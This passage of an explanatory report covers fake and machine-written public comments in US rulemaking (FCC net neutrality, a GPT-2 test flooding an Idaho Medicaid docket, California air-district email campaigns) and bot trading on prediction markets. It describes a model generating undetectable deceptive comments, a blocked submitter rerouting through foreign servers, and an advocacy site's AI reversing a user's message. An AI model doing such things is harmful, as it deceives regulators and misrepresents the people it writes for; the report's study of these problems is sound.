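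YouGov promised to repeat the survey, with fieldwork under way by early summer 2026. Williams said the repeat would use the 2024 method with all the safeguards, and that the Bible Society was also looking for companies to run probability surveys. He expected the next report "probably in October", but the results do not appear to be public yet. A lower figure from YouGov would be consistent with its account of the fraud but would not show how much fraud there had been, since both churchgoing and the panel may have changed since 2024. A probability survey would be a better test of whether there has been a revival, especially if it used the British Social Attitudes questions, so that its results could be compared with earlier years.

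## Fake comments on US net neutrality rules in 2017

Critics could check the churchgoing survey against a random sample, but there is no such benchmark for public comments on a proposed regulation. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received millions of fake comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet service providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. The people behind them used lists of names and simple software, since language models could not yet write convincing comments. The case still shaped the federal government's later advice on machine-written comments.

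### What an agency must do with comments

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must invite interested people to submit "data, views, or arguments". It must then consider the relevant material and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure.

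Richard Pierce, an ACUS senior fellow, argued in a statement published with the recommendation that agencies should not consider the number of comments when making a decision, because that number does not reliably measure public opinion.

The number of comments still matters politically. Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow, agrees that rulemaking is not a public vote, but thinks a large number of comments can alert an agency to concern in Congress or to public resistance that it had missed. Her example is the Coast Guard's plan in the early 2000s for live weapons practice zones in the Great Lakes, which the agency considered justified and low-risk but eventually abandoned. She believes the Coast Guard would have learned of the opposition earlier if it had seriously sought comments.

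Randolph May, a third senior fellow, had taken part in every FCC net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years. He inferred that both sides expected the comment count to matter because they put so much effort into raising it.

### Who sent the fake comments

New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of an investigation in May 2021. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million were fake, according to an Associated Press report on the findings (Arbel, 2021).

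| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry's fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Internal documents show that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. They were supposed to recruit commenters with rewards such as gift cards, but they used real consumers' names without asking them. One company copied details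 that had leaked in a data breach. The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

The 19-year-old college student used software to generate false names, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. According to a 2018 FCC statement that criticised the agency's own conduct, nearly eight million comments came from email domains associated with FakeMailGenerator.com. Most of these were probably the student's.

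About 80% of the comments were fake, so the overall count was almost useless as a measure of what the real commenters thought. Assuming every comment took a side, 39% of all comments would have favoured repeal if every real commenter had opposed it, and 58% if every real commenter had supported it.

Earlier researchers tried to separate real comments from fake ones by their wording, and estimated that only about 800,000 were likely to be unique and authentic. More than 99% of those, by their estimate, opposed repeal. But this group excludes real people who signed a form letter, and people who write their own comments may feel more strongly than others. Researchers in the same line of work also estimated that about 17 million of all the comments supported repeal, which is impossible if more than nine million fake comments opposed it.

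Many of the fake comments were easy to spot. One campaign generated 1.3 million comments by swapping synonyms in a template. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each has 6,561 (3⁸) versions, but they all share a structure that an analyst can find. Someone also filed ten comments as Elvis Presley. Schneier, in *AIs and Fake Comments*, warned that language models would make it much easier to give each comment its own style and examples.

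### Settlements with the lead generators

Three companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million and change how they run advocacy campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient later agreed to pay another $615,000. LCX and Lead ID each allegedly fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Ifficient also settled with Colorado over more than 840,000 fake responses.

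The six companies agreed to pay New York a total of about $5 million, slightly more than the industry group had spent on the comments. A penalty of that size might discourage other contractors. But the first settlements came more than three years after the FCC's decision, and the broadband companies paid nothing because James's office concluded that they had not broken New York law.

### How the FCC treated the volume

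The FCC voted 3–2 to repeal the rules in December 2017. In its final order, it said it had not relied on comments without substance, including thousands of nearly identical ones that only stated a position. It refused to delay the decision over fake names and noted that the law did not require it to verify anyone's identity.

In a letter to a member of Congress (FCC, 2018), Pai added that the agency did not base its decision on the number of comments or give any comment more weight because of who sent it. He wrote that he was not aware of any evidence that false names had affected the decision. When people complained that somebody had used their name, the FCC invited them to file a statement about it in the public record.

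The FCC did use the number of comments in one argument. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, had asked it to add consumers' complaints about internet providers to the record. The FCC refused, partly on the ground that it had already received over 22 million comments discussing consumers' views. It thought the complaints were very unlikely to reveal a problem that advocates had missed. That may have been true, because advocates had also filed long submissions, but the number of comments didn't support it, since most of them were fake.

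The FCC also said that the repetitive comments had not impeded its work. May disagreed, recalling that their volume often overwhelmed the filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments with useful data.

The repeal largely survived a court challenge in 2019, which Justia summarises in *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The FCC reclaimed its authority over broadband in *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2024), but a court then overturned that decision.

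### Weiss's test in Idaho

In 2019, Harvard undergraduate Max Weiss tested whether a language model could fill a federal docket with more convincing comments. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), he had learned how much advocacy groups valued comment periods and realised that bots could easily flood them.

Weiss chose a proposal from Idaho to make some people report their work to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he collected 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 states, replaced local names with names from Idaho, and used the comments to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

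A program submitted these comments between 26 and 30 October, waiting a random time between submissions. The site blocked Weiss's computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. By the end, the machine-written comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 on the docket. Weiss estimated that such an operation would cost less than $100.

He then recruited people through MTurk to tell a sample of his comments apart from the others. The 108 who passed a preliminary test with obvious examples were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. They identified 31% of the machine-written comments and mistook a third of the others for machine output, often because of typing errors, capital letters or a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]".

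The test somewhat favoured GPT-2. Weiss had selected its better comments and included only short ones, and people spent about 14 seconds on each. An official who read more carefully might have done better. But GPT-2 was primitive by current standards, and a newer model would need much less human selection.

Weiss had marked his comments with short tags so he could identify them later. On 4 November, the first business day after the comment period closed, he notified the federal agency that ran the docket and formally withdrew all 1,001. He also gave the agency a list of the comments that were not his.

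### The 2021 federal recommendation

ACUS adopted its recommendation in June 2021, six weeks after the New York report. It contains 17 points, none of them binding, and distinguishes three kinds of comment:

| Kind of comment | Definition | Main advice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Submitted in large volumes by members of the public, often with the same wording | Use software to group duplicates. It is acceptable to post one example, but the reported total should include all of them. |
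| Computer-generated | Software, not a person, produced the substance | Flag or separate these where feasible, check that commenters are human, and disclose any that influenced the final rule. |
| Falsely attributed | Carries the name of someone who did not submit it | Let that person ask for its removal or anonymisation, even after the deadline. |

These categories separate problems that were mixed together in the 2017 docket. An organised campaign of form letters from willing people is legitimate participation. The industry's comments were falsely attributed, whether a person or a program wrote them. Weiss's comments were computer-generated but did not impersonate anyone by name, because the form he used asked only for the text.

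Assisted comments are harder to classify. If someone asks a chatbot to improve the wording of an opinion they already hold, the substance is still theirs. If they ask it for reasons to oppose a rule and submit the result, software has produced most of the substance, though they may sincerely agree with it. Agencies treat comments drafted by a company's lawyers as the company's own views, and Mendelson thinks individuals who use an organisation's wording in a campaign deserve the same treatment.

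ACUS expressly left open how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. May and Pierce wanted ACUS to consider discouraging mass comments in a later project, and Mendelson wanted guidance on how to answer them.

### Reading only for substance

Both Pierce and the FCC want agencies to disregard the number of comments and consider the evidence and arguments in them. This was a fairly good defence against fake comments in 2017, when most of them had little substance. It still works for claims an agency can check. If a comment points out an arithmetic error, the agency can confirm it without knowing who or what found it.

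The value of personal testimony depends on whether the experience happened. One of Weiss's comments came from a supposed social worker with more than 35 years' experience, who described families without computers, internet or phones. That account would be relevant to a rule requiring people to report their work, but only if a real social worker wrote it. Another comment began "As a physician and health educator", and none of the people who judged it recognised it as machine-written. Pai's policy of giving no extra weight to a commenter's identity works for legal arguments, but an agency cannot sensibly assess personal testimony that way.

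The number of people who report a problem can also be evidence about the problem itself. One person who reports that a form is impossible to complete may have misunderstood it, but if a thousand people independently report the same difficulty, the form is probably at fault. An agency that reads comments only for their substance would still want to know how common the problem is, but a language model can generate a thousand different false accounts of it.

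Some rules also depend on values. Mendelson mentions the Bureau of Land Management, which must balance recreation and scenery against mining and timber on public land. The public's preferences are relevant to such a decision but don't settle it. Agencies could learn more about those preferences from a random-sample survey than from the comments in a docket, but the law still entitles people to submit their views.

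Fake comments also add to the reading an agency has to do. Software can reduce a million identical letters to one, but it cannot safely discard comments that make different points. At three minutes each, 20,000 varied comments would take one person 1,000 hours to read, or about six months of full-time work. Agencies can use language models to group comments by argument, but if the software misses a significant point, someone may have grounds to challenge the rule in court. A group that wanted to delay a rule could therefore benefit from sending plausible objections even if nobody counted them.

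Agencies can reasonably ignore comment totals when deciding whether an argument is correct, but they still need some way to check who is commenting. Instead of verifying everyone, they could investigate unverified stories that might change the rule before relying on them, or they could contact a sample of commenters. Planning Magazine reports that a California air district contacted a sample after a suspicious campaign in 2025.

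### Regulations.gov and the proposed federal law

Most federal agencies take comments through a shared website, Regulations.gov. By 2021, it let organisations submit comments in bulk through a dedicated interface and had tools to help agencies check that commenters were human. Such a check would have made Weiss's simple program harder to use, but it offers less protection against current agents. In the survey tests by Rilla and her colleagues, Google's reCAPTCHA flagged only about a third of agent runs.

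In May 2024, the House of Representatives passed without opposition a bill on computer-generated comments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) traced the bill's proposals to the ACUS recommendation. The bill would not have blocked AI-written comments (Government Executive, *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking*, 2024). It went to a Senate committee and did not become law.

The bill's sponsor, the Republican Clay Higgins, introduced a new version in July 2026. His office argued that large numbers of computer-generated comments dilute the views of real people and create a false impression of public opinion. The bill met more opposition this time, and a House committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

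The text prepared for that vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where practicable and adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments. The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, would have to update the site to match.

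The human check applies only to submission, so a person could paste in an AI-written comment and pass. It also would not show that the name on the comment was genuine. The check might have stopped the student's automated submissions in 2017, but not someone who typed in comments under names from a marketing list. The label for mass comments covers only those that are identical or "substantively identical", so a campaign could avoid it by giving each comment a different argument. California's SB 1159 addresses non-human comments at the state level.

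The bill would give agencies a year to adopt their policies, but it would give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them. Agencies would therefore have to write their policies before receiving that advice.

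## The South Coast air district's gas appliance rule

In June 2025, an air pollution regulator in Southern California rejected two proposed rules on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails against them through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. Some people named as senders later said they knew nothing about the emails. Nobody has established how many senders consented, whether AI wrote the emails, or whether the emails changed the vote, although campaigners and some news reports cite the case as proof that AI-written comments can defeat a regulation.

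### What the rules would have done

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rule 1111, which covered furnaces, and Rule 1121, which covered water heaters. Gas furnaces and gas water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have set manufacturers a sales target for electric heat pumps and heat-pump water heaters, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, and would probably have passed the cost on to buyers. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent six tons of emissions a day and save about 2,500 lives.

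The district's board, which includes mayors and city council members, voted 7–5 against the rules on 6 June and sent them back to a committee. As of March 2026, the board had not said when it would consider them again.

### The campaign and its organisers' replies

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the emails in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said that he had needed emails from real voters quickly and that CiviClick had guaranteed results. When the district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, district staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first, or about 15,000 if the total was about 20,000. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than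 half a million people from its own database, or about 25 for every email.

In the interview, Klink wrongly said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that together they would have forced all new buildings to be all-electric. If CiviClick gave people the same description, some may have sincerely opposed rules that the district had not proposed.

In February 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick. GovTech republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink declined an interview but wrote in a statement that the emails were an important part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. He said the district's staff had done a poor job of telling millions of people about the rules' high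 cost, so he had used CiviClick, a "trusted partner", to inform people and make it easy for them to contact board members. He did not say who had paid for the campaign or how much it cost.

CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper at first, but it has since denied sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a *Fast Company* article. Clevinger also told the *Los Angeles Times* and Takemura that the company had used no AI tools in this campaign, although it offers them to clients.

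### Why five replies cannot give a rate

The district's staff had noticed several oddities in the emails. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Others appeared to come from different people but had the same CiviClick address. Neither proves fraud, because a careless template could explain the thanks and an advocacy platform may send emails on its users' behalf.

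The district then contacted 172 of the listed senders and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to do so. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. The district decided this was too little evidence to judge the whole batch.

That conclusion was right. Even if the five were a random sample of all senders, three out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the share of emails that were unauthorised. The point estimate of 60% would correspond to about 12,000 emails.

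The five people who replied were probably not a random sample of the 172, because the other 167 did not reply. The share of the 172 emails that were unauthorised could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 had sent their emails, to 99%, if none had.

The people who replied may also have differed from those who did not. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending an email. If people whose names were used without permission were five times as likely to reply, three denials and two confirmations would suggest that about 23% of the emails were unauthorised. However, nobody replies from an invented or abandoned address. If unauthorised emails were only a fifth as likely as authorised ones to have someone who replied, the same five answers would suggest about 88%.

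The denials are still evidence that the campaign used some names without permission, unless all three people had forgotten what they sent. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending anything. Four more people are too few to give a reliable rate. Residents can also look themselves up on the website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*. This may lead to more denials, but people who are already suspicious are the most likely to use the site.

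About 100 answers from randomly chosen senders would be enough to estimate the unauthorised share to within 10 percentage points. At the response rate the district got, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and those who replied might still be unrepresentative. Repeated phone calls and letters to a smaller random sample would probably work better.

### Whether AI wrote the emails

CiviClick's products make AI use plausible. The company told *Fast Company* that its platform asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and uses AI to turn their answers into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) reports the company's claim that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag its AI-generated messages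 as form emails.

Clevinger said in the sponsored interview that the campaign had used personalised messages instead of standard form letters. That doesn't contradict his later denial, because people could have written their own emails, or simple software could have combined prewritten sentences, as in one of the 2017 net neutrality campaigns. The district reviewed the emails' language and technical data and found them suspicious, but it did not establish that AI had written them, so headlines that call all 20,000 emails AI-generated go further than the evidence.

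If CiviClick kept each draft and a log of what the sender saw and clicked, an investigator could probably use those records to determine who wrote the text and whether the sender approved it.

### Similar emails in North Carolina and the Bay Area

CiviClick's platform had already caused a dispute in Forsyth County, North Carolina. In July 2025, the county's seven commissioners began receiving emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by Williams Companies. Commissioner Dan Besse counted 1,000 to 1,500. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that some arrived at 3 a.m. and that one came from an address beginning "sexdemon". When Besse and board chairman Don Martin replied to some of the emails, constituents said they had not sent any and did not know about the project.

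A Williams representative said residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft, and that some might have forgotten doing so. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for the company, told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis" to supporting energy infrastructure. He did not confirm that they had agreed to the specific message. He apologised and said Williams had asked the groups running the campaign to stop.

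Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick does not run campaigns and is only "a conduit". That is hard to reconcile with his statement in the sponsored interview about California that "we" had contacted half a million people from "our database of advocates". A company that chooses whom to contact and guarantees the number of emails has more responsibility for ensuring consent than one that only provides software.

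A second California campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, used it to email board members of the San Francisco Bay Area's air district. The emails asked for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a records request. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed at least 10 were sent without the consent of the people named. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, called the email in his name a forgery.

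| Campaign | Emails | Listed senders who denied sending them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | More than 20,000 | Three of the five who answered the district | Board rejected the rules |
| Forsyth County | 1,000 to 1,500 | A handful who answered commissioners | Board unanimously criticised the pipeline |
| Bay Area | At least 85 | At least 10 | Staff proposed a one-year delay |

The evidence on consent is strongest for the Bay Area campaign, although it was much smaller. At least 10 of the 85 known emails there (12%) were unauthorised. In the South Coast case, the three denials found by the district and the four found by the Sierra Club cover at most seven of more than 20,000 emails.

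### Wording, consent and funding

Critics of these campaigns often combine three complaints that need different evidence and remedies. One is that AI wrote the text. If a person read an AI-written email, agreed with it and sent it, the email was an assisted response, and the board learned that a real constituent opposed the rules. The board might have overestimated how much effort or knowledge went into the email, but form letters have the same problem.

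A person's approval of a message is only meaningful if they read it. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes using an advocacy site to write to California's attorney general about a media merger. She thanked him for trying to block it, and the site's AI changed her message to ask him to drop his opposition. Antell noticed the change, but someone in a hurry might have missed it and sent the opposite of their opinion.

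Using someone's name without consent is more serious, and would be just as wrong if a human had written every email. The broad consent Atchie described falls somewhere in between. Agreeing once to support reliable energy does not mean a person has taken a position on 24 miles of pipe near their home. Campaign organisers could avoid this problem by sending each person the final text and waiting for approval.

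Officials may mistake a paid campaign for spontaneous opposition if its funding is hidden, even when every sender is sincere. Clevinger said Klink had raised the money for the South Coast emails, but neither has named the donors. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas). This connection is a reason to ask whether Sempra contributed, but not evidence that it did, because the firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs a separate business.

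A little more is known about the funding of the Bay Area campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. Chevron belongs to the Council and owns a refinery that the air district regulates. But the *Chronicle* had already reported on the emails by March, so a later payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them. The Council did not tell Green what the money was for. It said that it supports incentives and consumer choice over mandates, and blamed refinery regulation for California's high fuel costs.

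### Whether the emails decided the South Coast vote

Insiders at the district told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. A UCLA writer who watched the meeting recalled in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, a board member who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

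In an advertisement for CiviClick, Klink also said he believed the company's work had made "the ultimate difference". Consultants benefit from a reputation for winning, and environmental groups have a reason to credit the emails because doing so casts doubt on a vote they lost. Agreement between the two sides is therefore not very strong evidence that the emails affected the vote.

Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but a switch by one member would only have produced a 6–6 tie. Two of the seven who voted no would have had to switch for the rules to pass.

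Those members were under a lot of other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney for the Los Angeles area, warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The threat was credible because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. SoCalGas and its allies had also encouraged mayors and other officials to testify and pass resolutions against the rules. SoCalGas called this outreach a regular part of rulemaking, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

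Board members who were local politicians themselves may have given more weight to the opposition from local governments than to the emails. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025) reports that Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, voted no and said she had talked to many residents and had not been swayed by special interests. The article argues that residents were repeating the gas company's misleading arguments. If so, the company influenced her vote through real people, and removing false emails would not have changed it.

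The emails probably added to the impression of widespread opposition, but the evidence doesn't show that they changed two votes. The impression may also have been partly accurate, because even if 60% of the emails were unauthorised, about 8,000 real ones would remain, far more than the board normally receives. Supporters had organised too. Earthjustice, for example, used a web page titled *Tell SoCal regulators* to ask people to urge the district to keep the rules strong.

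In North Carolina, the emails seem to have backfired. Besse had doubted he could get four votes against the pipeline on the Republican-majority board, but the commissioners voted unanimously to ask federal officials to deny the permit unless Williams resolved safety and environmental concerns. They had other reasons, including the danger of putting another pipeline beside three existing ones, but Martin said the emails had made people question the company's honesty. The commissioners had discovered the problem before the vote just by replying to some of the emails.

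In spring 2026, staff at the Bay Area air district recommended delaying its water heater rule by a year. The board decided on 13 May to go ahead with the rule, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement from Evergreen Action, a climate group that supports the rule. A policy expert quoted by Green in October was still unsure whether the district's rules would survive.

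### Calls for prosecution

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. In March, they asked Bonta and three Bay Area district attorneys to investigate the Speak4 campaign. Twenty-two state and local officials then called for an investigation of both, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura reported in March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced findings since.

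Prosecutors could demand CiviClick's sending records and the names of Klink's donors, which neither the district nor journalists have obtained. New York's attorney general used such powers in the net neutrality case, although that investigation took more than three years.

*Bloomberg* reported in June 2026 that energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large numbers of comments, often produced with automation and AI. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes *Bloomberg*'s finding that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. This reporting is evidence of a wider trend, but it does not show who consented in the South Coast.

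### How local agencies could verify commenters

Nastri told the South Coast board in March that staff were considering a secure website for future comments and a "more aggressive" check of the existing emails. By June, the district was also considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports SB 1159, the state bill on comments from AI systems, but argues that agencies also need ways to verify comments.

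Human verification would block simple automation but, like the check in the federal bill, would not show that the person named on a comment had agreed to it. Screening for AI-written text could reject a comment from a resident who used a chatbot to improve their English and accept a forged email that a person had typed.

Two planning specialists interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a postcode, which would be easy for residents and less intrusive than an identity document. That could help keep out comments from other regions, but a company with a database of local voters probably already has their postcodes.

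The district could check consent more directly by emailing each listed sender a copy of the comment and counting it only after the person clicked a confirmation link. This would catch comments sent in real people's names without their knowledge, if the listed addresses belonged to them. It would not catch someone who created new email accounts for invented residents, so the district might also need to phone or write to a random sample of senders. Officials who receive only a few hundred emails could reply to some of them before the vote, as the Forsyth County commissioners did.

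Every extra step will also deter some genuine commenters. Online commenting has made it easier for people with disabilities, caring responsibilities or shift work to take part, and some of them may not want to give an agency more personal data. The district could deter fewer people by verifying commenters privately and publishing their comments without names.

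## Automated trading on Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, both let software trade, and programs probably place most of the trades on Polymarket. Prices can still be accurate, because they depend on how much money traders stake on each side rather than on the number of traders. A prediction market therefore doesn't need to know whether each trader is a different person, as an air district does when it counts emails from residents. The bigger problems are that automated trading can inflate the volume figures and that anyone, human or machine, can move the price with little money when few people are trading.

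### How a price comes to be read as a probability

On both exchanges, traders post offers in an order book, a public list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell. If one trader offers 60 cents for a "yes" contract and another offers 40 cents for a "no" contract, Polymarket takes the combined dollar, gives each trader a contract, and later pays the dollar to whoever was right. Both traders think they got a good deal, so the price lies between their estimates of the probability.

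Reading a contract's price as a probability gives more weight to people who stake more. Suppose 90 people think an event has a 40% chance and stake $10 each on "no", while ten people think it has an 80% chance and stake $210 each on "yes". The market balances when "yes" costs 70 cents and "no" costs 30 cents, because the $2,100 on "yes" and the $900 on "no" then each buy 3,000 contracts. The price implies a 70% chance, although the average estimate is 44%. Whether 70% is the better forecast depends on whether the ten people know something the others don't. The same is true if the ten are programs, or one program with ten accounts.

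Many institutions use these prices. Burch's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, reports that Kalshi supplies probabilities to CNN and CNBC, and that Bloomberg, the Federal Reserve and equity analysts have access to its data. Polymarket sells data to hedge funds, news outlets and AI developers. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi may forecast key economic data better than surveys and traditional derivatives do, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026).

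It is reasonable to use market prices to forecast events, but not to measure public opinion. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) notes that major news outlets cited prediction-market odds during the 2024 US election as real-time indicators of public sentiment. The odds were estimates of who would win. Polymarket also formally barred people in the United States from trading at the time, although they could get around the ban with software that hid their location. According to one study that Burch cites, 90% of prediction-market users are men.

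### The claim that AI agents make up 30% of the market

Blogs and trade publications often state that AI agents account for about 30% of prediction markets. The figure sometimes refers to trading volume and sometimes to wallets, which are blockchain accounts. In January 2026, a blockchain company's blog, BlockEden.xyz (2026), put the agents' share at over 30% of volume without citing a source.

The version about wallets appeared that March in CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*. It credits an analytics platform called LayerHub with finding that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents, but doesn't explain how LayerHub identified agents. Most of the article is an interview with the head of Valory, a company whose AI agent trades on Polymarket for its users. blocmates' *Is the Human Layer in Crypto Dying?* later repeated the figure alongside two that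 count different things, agents' share of volume (18%) and bots' share of accounts in a group of 10,582 active traders (8.3%).

Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) is more useful because it explains its method. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, analysed all 1.65 billion Polymarket trades from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if there was a month in which the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Of 2.35 million wallets, 12,685 (about 0.5%) met this test. They placed 63% of the trades but accounted for 28% of the money traded.

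The 30% claim is therefore roughly right for automated trading by value and probably far too high for wallets. If 30% of wallets were automated, there would be about 700,000 of them, and nearly all would have to be too slow or too inactive for Bitquery to notice. The share by value falls to 24% if Bitquery counts a wallet only in the months when it met the test, and rises to 44% with a looser test based on when orders were filled.

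None of these figures measures the use of AI, because a program with a few fixed rules can trade all night, and a language model that trades once a day would look like a person. It is unknown how many Polymarket traders use AI agents. Even less is known about Kalshi, because outsiders cannot trace its trades to individual accounts as they can on Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain.

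Automation is most common where speed matters most:

| Time left before the market settles | Share of money traded by machine-run wallets |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 31% |
| An hour to a day | 26% |
| A day to a week | 19% |
| More than a week | 16% |

Armani (2026), *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, found a similar pattern in cryptocurrency contracts using a different test for bots, based mainly on how many trades an account made. Bots accounted for 62% of volume in 15-minute contracts but 31% in contracts lasting four hours to a week. Contracts on whether bitcoin will rise in the next 15 minutes are a poor measure of public opinion. People still account for most of the volume in the slower markets that journalists and economists are more likely to quote.

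### Whether bots know more than people

A trader who regularly makes a profit before fees is probably buying contracts for less than they are worth, which pushes the price towards the right value. Bots' profits are therefore rough evidence of whether they make prices more accurate.

Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reported that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket wallets were bots. The figure comes from a simple review of the leaderboard, which lists only the biggest winners. Jeff points out in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (2026), a note for the investment firm IOSG Ventures, that this figure shows little about how bots do as a group. He relies instead on figures from Valory, which reported that 37% of its agents were in profit, compared with 7% to 13% of people. But Valory sells the agents, and it released the figure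 about a month after launch.

Bitquery found no such advantage. In markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, 34% of machine-run wallets made a profit after fees, compared with 38% of other wallets. Before fees, the machine-run wallets lost about $473,000 and the others gained about $772,000. These amounts are small relative to the $860 million traded, and nine days is a short period, but the results don't suggest that automated traders as a group know more than people do.

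Some bots make money by reacting faster. Chepkova describes one whose wallet reportedly grew from about $300 to more than $400,000 in a month. It tracked the price of bitcoin and other currencies on large exchanges and bought 15-minute Polymarket contracts before their prices caught up. Such trades make the contract price more current, but they add no information that wasn't already public.

### Removing inconsistent prices

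The clearest benefit of automated trading is correcting inconsistent prices. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. Such trades, known as arbitrage, push the two prices up until they add up to a dollar.

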